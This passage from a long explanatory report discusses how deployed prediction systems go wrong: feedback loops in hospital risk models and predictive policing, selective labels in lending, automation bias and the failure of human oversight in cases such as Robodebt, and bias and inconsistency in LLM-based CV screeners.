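The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. A higher AUROC can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on how doctors treated patients before, which the AUROC does not show. In simulations, the AUROC of harmful models rose by more than 0.1 even without extreme treatment effects.

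The researchers also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it has made no difference to patients. Either doctors still treat everyone as before, or they have changed treatment only where it has no effect. The proof depends on the model using a single yes-or-no feature. With more features, benefits to some patients could cancel out harm to others with the same score, and the model would still look calibrated.

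Retraining can entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO, a treatment that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO from such patients, the patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, nobody will notice, because no one in this group receives it.

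Some of these patients might have died on ECMO too. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so its doctors cannot tell from the deaths whether the 9% prediction was right.

### Models that look worse because they work

Many warning systems belong in the last row of the table because they lead doctors to treat high-risk patients who would otherwise not have been treated in time. If the treatment works, these patients become harder to tell apart from everyone else, and the AUROC falls. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop, so the model appears to overestimate the risk. More successful treatment makes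 the model look less accurate, so a hospital might switch it off.

Retraining can do more damage than a bad evaluation. Suppose 100 patients in the invented hospital each have a 30% risk of serious infection without early treatment. Their score of 0.30 exceeds the alert threshold of 0.1, so staff give early antibiotics, and only 6 patients develop the infection. The developers retrain on these records, and the next model gives similar patients a score of 0.06. This is too low to set off an alert, so staff don't treat these patients early, and 30 in 100 develop the infection. When the developers retrain again, the score returns to 0.30.

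This cycle never ends because no single score matches the risk it produces. Any score above 0.1 leads to a risk of 6%, and any other score leads to a risk of 30%. The convergence condition fails at the threshold, where a tiny change in the score changes the treatment. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a large class of learning algorithms converges to stability however the data respond, provided that a mixture of models counts as stable. In the hospital, this would mean alerting staff to five in six of these patients at random, which is stable but makes no medical sense.

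Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the damage that using and retraining models can cause. This damage can spread from one model to another. If alerts about kidney failure save lives, a separate model that predicts deaths will receive records that no longer match patients' risk. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the people affected by predictions.

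Scotland's health service met this problem when it updated SPARRA, a score that estimates people's risk of emergency admission to hospital. Family doctors could already see version 3 scores and may have helped high-risk patients stay out of hospital. The data for version 4 could therefore understate those patients' risk without help. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* lists such effects among the practical difficulties of replacing a model already in use.

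One solution is to predict the outcome under a stated treatment. The invented hospital could estimate each patient's risk without early antibiotics, E[Y(0) | X], and with them, E[Y(1) | X]. Neither quantity changes just because staff treat more people. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach, but most hospitals lack the data that these researchers say it needs: either data from randomised trials or records of everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes.

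AUROC can also fall for reasons less favourable to the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results such as the Epic model's poor performance at Michigan could partly reflect successful treatment, but this is possible only if staff saw the scores and acted on them. A hospital can rule out this explanation by running a model without showing anyone the scores, as Mass General Brigham did with version 2.

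### Police patrols and crime records

Predictive policing uses past crime data to decide where to send patrols. In PredPol, the best-known product, each recorded incident temporarily raises the expected crime rate in the same area, an approach borrowed from a model of earthquake aftershocks. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published version of the algorithm to drug offences in Oakland, California. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), some neighbourhoods had 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as others. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

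Lum and Isaac compared the police records with estimates of drug use based on public health surveys. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reuse these data for three areas. The police had recorded 609 incidents in the first, 379 in the second and 7 in the third, but the estimated daily drug offences were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The first area had 87 times as many records as the third but only about 1.6 times as many estimated offences.

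Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for past incidents in areas A and B respectively. Each morning an officer draws a ball, returns it, and patrols the area it stands for. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is random and depends on the starting numbers. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually goes only to B.

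Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they reach the police wherever the officer is. The table shows how often an officer would go to the first Oakland area when choosing between it and one other area. The last column applies the researchers' formula to their figures, giving reports and discoveries equal weight.

| Other area | Share that matches drug use | Discoveries only | Discoveries and reports |
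|---|---|---|---|
| Second area | 57% | 100% | 60% |
| Third area | 61% | 100% | 66% |

With reports included, the distortion is only three to five percentage points. This assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which they do not. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom reported crimes.

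Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction, which is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often the police visit. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, the department drops 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. If p is the share of visits to A, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, the chances of adding a ball are now

A: p · λ_A · (1 − p)

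B: (1 − p) · λ_B · p

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for both, so the urn fills in proportion to the crime rates. The department can leave the prediction software unchanged and alter only the data fed into it. In simulations of PredPol over a year, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right ratio. But the method relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record an offence in one area and overlook the same behaviour in another, the correction preserves that bias.

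### Loans that nobody makes

Like courts, lenders have selective labels, because they learn only whether the applicants they accepted repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues construct a case in which this ruins retraining even though the model doesn't affect anyone's behaviour. Every applicant would repay. One in ten belongs to group A and the rest to group B, and the model has a single weight, which favours A over B unless it is zero. With complete data, the lender would set the weight to zero. If the lender starts with any higher weight, it lends only to A, sees every borrower repay, and retrains the model to favour A as strongly as possible. It never learns that group B would repay, because it never lends to them. Similarly, a job applicant whom many employers reject on one model's advice may never get the chance to prove the model wrong.

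The researchers propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data. The lender specifies a range for each person's probability of repaying, and the algorithm minimises the error under nearly the worst case in that range. In a simulated lending market, this came close to the results of retraining with everyone's outcomes. The guarantee depends on how good the range is, and a lender that knows nothing about the people it rejects has to allow anything from 0% to 100%.

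### How strong the loops are in practice

The Oakland study shows what an algorithm could do, but it doesn't measure what happened after a police force bought one. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's reply that it excluded drug crimes from its predictions because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This weakens the Oakland result as evidence about the product, since burglary victims are much more likely than drug users to call the police.

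Officers may also ignore the predictions, in which case the forecasts cannot affect the data. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed real PredPol forecasts and found disparities between the communities they targeted, but could not establish whether officers had spent time in the predicted areas. Most police departments did not answer that question, and the few that did could not recall or said the predictions had led to no arrests.

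When officers follow the algorithm's directions, their patrols may prevent crime, which the urn model leaves out. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) used data from a large US jurisdiction and found that algorithm-directed patrols reduced serious property crime. Fewer crimes mean fewer records, which counteracts the runaway loop. The size of this effect is uncertain. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

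A trial in Los Angeles alternated between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. It found no significant difference between the two in arrests by race. Semsar and colleagues object that the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use of the algorithm. Comparing single days is a poor way to detect a feedback loop that builds up over months.

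Their own study simulates 300 days of policing in Baltimore, using the city's crime records from 2018 and 2019. It compares predictive policing with the older practice of sending patrols to past hot spots. Both produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was more accurate and less biased on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some runs, patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. The direction of a loop therefore depends on the local records, and abandoning the software would not remove the loop if the police went back to patrolling past hot spots.

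Hospitals provide better evidence that predictions change what people do. In the randomised trial at MetroHealth, alerts from Epic's first sepsis model sped up antibiotic treatment. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so the alerts changed the data it used to calculate later scores.

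## What people do with the output

Designers of warning systems usually assume that staff will act on correct alerts and disregard false ones. In practice, people also follow wrong advice and ignore correct advice, and some offices treat the output as the decision.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite other evidence against it. They sometimes act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

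In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

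| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how often the radiologists would have been right alone. It also does not show that AI makes screening worse overall, since that depends on how often the AI is wrong. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

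AI systems also mislead people when they fail to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also spent less time looking at these cases.

Experience seems to help people resist an AI's errors, though not equally in every task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

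Training doctors to be critical of language models' fluent advice does not fully protect them from its errors. A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using such models. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it averaged about 28 points in each.

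Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and links to its sources. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

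The researchers looked separately at the cases in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported CORA. These numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so the difference may partly reflect some wrong answers being more plausible than others.

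The same deference can lead people to act on a model's biases. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people without advice chose candidates from all groups at equal rates, while those advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

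### Ignoring right advice

People who have seen a system make mistakes may stop using it, even if they make more mistakes themselves. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews evidence that people often disregard a system's output unevenly. After Kentucky introduced a risk score for bail decisions, for example, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention.

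Doctors and nurses can also ignore good advice from a language model. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 officers an assistant that checked their notes during the consultation and raised a red alert about serious problems.

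Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Unheeded advice may help explain why the trial found no clear benefit. The low failure rate is another reason, because a modest effect is hard to detect when there are few failures to prevent.

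Staff who ignore an alert are not always at fault, because a system may raise more alerts than they have time to check. This is called alert overload. Suppose the nurses in the invented hospital can check 100 alerts. At the present threshold they get 115, 18 of them for infected patients. If they cannot tell which alerts matter and check any 100, they will reach about 16 infected patients. The developers then lower the threshold, so that the system flags 24 of the 30 infected patients but raises 300 alerts. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 80%, but the nurses can check only a third of the alerts and reach about 8 infected patients.

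The ward would have been better off with the old threshold, even though the system has improved on paper. The real outcome may be worse than calculated here, because repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond to the next. The example is plausible, since Epic's sepsis model raised several false alerts for every true one at most hospitals.

### Whether people and AI do better together

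Many organisations expect a person and a model to correct each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this expectation with 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average of the combination − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

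A g of 0.5 means the combination did better by half a standard deviation. The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies.

| Baseline | 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

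One set of experiments illustrates both outcomes. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people with the AI's advice were right 69% of the time. When the task was to identify birds, people scored 81%, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the advice, while people who are bad at it reject correct advice and accept wrong advice.

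The trials with doctors fit this pattern. On the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations, CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, and the physicians were right 82.6% of the time with its help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports an earlier trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, AI advice improved physicians' diagnoses, but the collaboration was not clearly better than the AI alone.

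These results count against the idea that adding a person is a safeguard with no downside, but they do not establish that hospitals should remove the doctor. Organisations rarely know in advance whether the person or the model will do better on a given task. The objection by Guerdan and colleagues, that such comparisons give people no credit for pursuing a broader goal than the recorded one, applies here too. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of 1,955 results included the AI working alone.

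### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on a system for long enough may get worse at doing the task without it. A Polish study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) caused alarm because it seemed to show this in experienced doctors. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth that can turn into cancer.

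*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the detection rate was 28.4% across 795 examinations. In the three months after, it fell to 22.4% across the 648 examinations that doctors performed without the AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

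Doctors may have come to rely on the marks, but the comparison cannot prove that they did. The patients differed between the two periods, and Zhou thinks some differences probably remained after adjusting for the recorded ones. The study also lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

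A Norwegian trial with a stronger design did not find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the share was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but the before and after figures were about the same once adjusted for differences between patients. Among the six experienced doctors, the share stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%.

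In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The Norwegian results make a fall that large unlikely, at least for polyps of this size, though some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase. Neither study covers people who learn the job with AI from the start. They might never acquire the skill that lets an experienced doctor notice a wrong suggestion.

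### When the output becomes the decision

In the experiments, a person at least looked at each case. Three public scandals show what happens when an office drops that step or reduces it to a formality. The software was to blame to very different degrees in the three, though they are often told as stories about bad algorithms.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013, and until August 2015 the system could issue a finding of fraud without human involvement. It looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which a federal appeals court considered in 2019, alleged that it then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no reply came within ten days, they alleged, the agency treated the claimant as a fraudster, with penalties of up to four times the disputed sum. The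 court let them proceed with their claim that this had denied people a fair hearing.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 of its fraud findings and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by MiDAS alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The software was a large part of the problem, because its matching produced so many false suspicions. But the agency chose to treat silence as proof of fraud and to dispense with review. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still too high for their involvement to count as a working safeguard.

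Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used only simple arithmetic. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or similar proof, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. Their tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year. They therefore appear to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits, and receive a demand to repay money they were entitled to.

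In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The computer divided by 26 correctly, so almost all the fault lay with the rule and with the decision to stop having officers gather evidence of what people had actually earned.

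Whether Robodebt counts as unintended behaviour depends on which intention is meant. The software did what its designers built it to do, so its design and revealed specifications matched. If the aim was to recover money that people really owed, the false debts reflected a gap between the ideal and design specifications, because average income was a poor proxy for fortnightly income. That description is too kind to officials who knew of the legal doubts and carried on. At best, they accepted the false debts as a consequence, and calling the result a malfunction would shift the blame from people to a machine.

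In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a learning algorithm as a risk model to select benefit applications for manual checks. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Other families came under suspicion without the model, because fraud teams had targeted whole childminding agencies.

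Parents were ruined mostly by the repayment rule applied afterwards. Those who could not document a small part of their own contribution often had to repay the entire allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts, which had upheld this strict reading of the law for years. The government resigned in January 2021. Unlike Michigan, the Dutch authority had staff check the selected applications, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they did not learn why an application had scored high.

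### Whether human oversight can work

Many governments respond to such cases by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that this often makes matters worse. He reports that the great majority of studies suggest people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. He also argues that requiring oversight reassures the public, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. When the system does harm, the vendor and the policymakers can blame the official who was supposed to stop it.

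The Dutch reviewers are close to what Green describes. The best counterevidence comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to a child and decide whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk that the child will be removed from home is high enough, the referral is flagged "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override the flag. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals to see what workers had done when the displayed score was wrong.

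Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% if the true score was higher and about 30% otherwise. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families whose true score was higher and about 15% of the others.

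The workers still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so it would be too much to say that they recognised the fault. But they did not follow the tool blindly. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still see the original records, where the data were correct, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The workers also had the authority to disagree.

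*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence, because it reports a randomised trial that measured what happened to the children. In another US county, teams of about five social workers decide each morning which reports to investigate. For 4,681 reports, the trial randomised whether the team could consult a score for the child's risk of entering foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

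The workers did not simply investigate the cases with the highest scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could pay more attention to what had changed. The researchers estimate that the workers with the tool did better than the score alone would have, but the researchers could not test this directly because the law did not allow full automation.

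So oversight can work, and these examples suggest that reviewers need time to look at the case, information that the model lacks or has garbled, and authority to overrule it. How the system presents its output also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of helping people check factual claims on which the AI was unsure. When the AI was right, people who saw the evidence it had gathered but not its verdict were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% without the evidence. Seeing the evidence did not make people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

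This reply is a better answer to Green's claim about what people can do than to his complaint about policy. A law can require a reviewer without providing any of these conditions, and an agency that buys software to save staff time has a reason not to provide them. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and to submit it to public review, before they adopt a system. But even good reviewers have to follow the rules. A Dutch official with unlimited time and a full explanation of the risk score would still have had to apply the rule that made parents repay everything.

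## General-purpose language models given a narrow job

Developers of the Epic sepsis model and Amazon's recruiting tool had to collect past cases, choose a prediction target and train a model to predict it. Developers of many newer tools instead pay for access to a large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and confine it to one job with written instructions. Some also fine-tune the model on examples of the job, though narrow fine-tuning can change its behaviour outside that job.

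### Instructions as the specification

An employer can make a CV screener by giving a general-purpose language model a few sentences of instructions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told a model to act as a hiring manager, showed it a job advertisement and a candidate's details, and asked for "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. These instructions are the screener's specification, but they leave open how many candidates to advance and how to weigh experience against education. The model fills these gaps with patterns from its general training, which the employer did not choose and cannot easily inspect.

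Commercial tools have longer instructions. Talenteria (2026), which sells recruitment software, told the campaign group Privacy International in a letter that the earlier version of its tool scored applicants on broad criteria such as experience, skills and education. The current version extracts more specific criteria from the job description. Employers write that description partly to attract applicants, but it also becomes part of the specification.

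Specifications in plain language are easy to write, but it is hard to tell whether they cover what the designers want. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes a question on Talenteria's platform that asked candidates which programming languages they knew. The recruiter's expected answer was Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. A candidate who listed Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL got one star out of four, because Java and C# were missing and Rust and SQL were not on the recruiter's list. A recruiter who wanted a capable programmer would probably have disagreed with that score. Talenteria replied that such questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work in a country.

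Inputs and outputs are open as well. Epic's model receives a fixed set of measurements and returns a score, whereas a language model accepts any text that an applicant submits and can return any text. Its output can also vary when the input stays the same. At each step the model gives every possible next word i a value zᵢ, and the software converts these values into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

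The model then usually draws a word at random, with probabilities that depend on a setting called temperature (T). Suppose that at T = 1 a CV has a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 5. At T = 0.5 the chances are 69% and 31%, and as T approaches 0, the chance of a 7 approaches 100%. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that, in practice, even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical results. Two of the services they used added randomness that the researchers could not control.

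The supplier can also change the model. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month and moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family after Privacy International's test. In February 2026, while States United was studying Google's AI search for *AI and Elections*, Google replaced some of the written answers with lists of links. An employer would have to repeat its tests after every such change, as a hospital would after installing a retrained model.

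### Identical CVs, different scores

Employers told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that they tend to automate the early stages of recruitment, such as scoring and ranking CVs, before a person deals with the candidate directly. An unreliable score can therefore get a candidate rejected before anyone reads the application.

In January and February 2026, Privacy International tested Talenteria and a second platform, Manatal, using free trials. Staff posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One employee sent the same CV to all ten legal jobs, and another did the same for the technologist jobs. They then repeated the test with CVs written by ChatGPT.

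| Platform and job | Employee's own CV | ChatGPT's CV |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer (out of 10) | 5.5 to 7.23 | Higher, varying by up to 0.44 |
| Talenteria, technologist (out of 10) | 1.9 to 3.3 | 4.4 to 4.57 |
| Manatal, technologist | 28% in eight of ten cases | Both 55% and 78% |

Two of the ten identical legal applications scored below 6. If this rate held and an employer rejected everyone who scored below 6, the candidate would have a one in five chance of being rejected through bad luck. Ten applications are too few to estimate the rate well, but enough to show that the same CV can get different scores.

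When the testers did set a threshold of 6, the platform applied it inconsistently. It rejected two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 but not others with the same score. That looks like an ordinary software fault, separate from the language model. In the platform's automated video interviews, the employee applying for the legal job gave the same scripted answers each time but received scores from 4.9 to 6.0.

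An employer can reduce random variation by scoring each CV several times and taking the average. If the runs are independent, averaging n scores divides the standard deviation by √n, so nine runs cut it to a third. Averaging does not reduce a preference that appears in every run.

Talenteria replied that qualified recruiters also judge the same CV differently. That is plausible, and Privacy International did not test any recruiters for comparison. It objects that recruiters can at least explain their judgements, while the platforms' written summaries did not show how each number was reached.

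### A preference for text written by models

ChatGPT's CVs scored higher even though they contained unfilled placeholders for the degree and university. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the testers had pasted the whole job advertisement into the prompt and asked ChatGPT to use it. Talenteria attributes the higher scores to matching terms and phrases. If so, overlap with the advertisement served as a proxy for suitability. The test cannot show whether AI authorship itself affected the scores, because the two CVs also differed in content.

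Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, held the content much more constant. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models became common, removed the summary at the top of each, and had a model write a new one from the rest of the CV. The same model then saw the two summaries and chose the stronger. The researchers used statistical controls for differences in length, tone and other signs of quality, and calculated

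bias = P(model chooses its own summary) − P(model chooses the human's)

The bias was 67% to 82% for the larger models. GPT-4o had the highest bias, which means it would choose its own summary in about 91 of 100 pairs of equal quality. The three models compared with human judges also chose their own summaries when the judges thought the human-written one was better.

GPT-4o's bias against human writing could partly be a preference for the style that language models share, so "self-preference" may be too narrow a name for it. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with those of another model, DeepSeek-V3, it chose DeepSeek's more often.

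In simulated hiring rounds for 24 occupations, candidates with a summary written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than the same candidates with a summary they had written themselves. Telling the model to ignore who had written the text reduced its bias towards its own writing from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. A majority vote between GPT-4o and two much smaller models, which had little of this bias, reduced it to 30%. But the smaller models may also be worse at judging candidates, so an employer would need to check whom the vote selects.

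The models received only the summaries, without a job advertisement or the rest of the CV, so style probably mattered more than it would in real screening. They also date from the GPT-4o era. Talenteria was using OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation when Privacy International submitted ChatGPT's CVs, so a preference for model-written text may have added to the effect of matching words.

### Applicants' names

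Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out matched applications under different names. Gao and colleagues did the same with 14 language models, giving each one 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, returned "yes" for candidates with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with typically Black names. In an earlier field experiment with large US employers, the gap was 1.6 points.

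None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of these results were not significant after correction for the number of tests. If an employer had moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini and then to GPT-5.4-mini with the same instructions, its results would have favoured White names, then slightly favoured Black names, then shown no detectable gap. The study includes only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that whole generation.

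Most of the newer models also said "yes" to women more often than to men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found the opposite tendency in salary estimates. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate what the candidate would earn. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, but these also contained words such as "decisive" where the female versions had words such as "empathetic".

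The researchers then used the same descriptive words for both genders in 300 of the CVs. When four of the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of them. When the instructions described a senior expert instead, the male details raised it in only one, so a short description of the model's role can affect whether a gender gap appears.

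The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since a model could invite more women to interview and still suggest lower pay for them. Vohra and Ravikiran cite earlier work by Nghiem and others in which models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but penalised the same groups when setting salaries.

Their own study found less. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models current in 2026. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. For hiring, they could rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four candidates. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race they measured. An employer can remove that advantage by shuffling the list. The study used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, so other profiles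 could still produce a gap.

Relying on an instruction to be fair is risky. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

### Voting rules from chatbots

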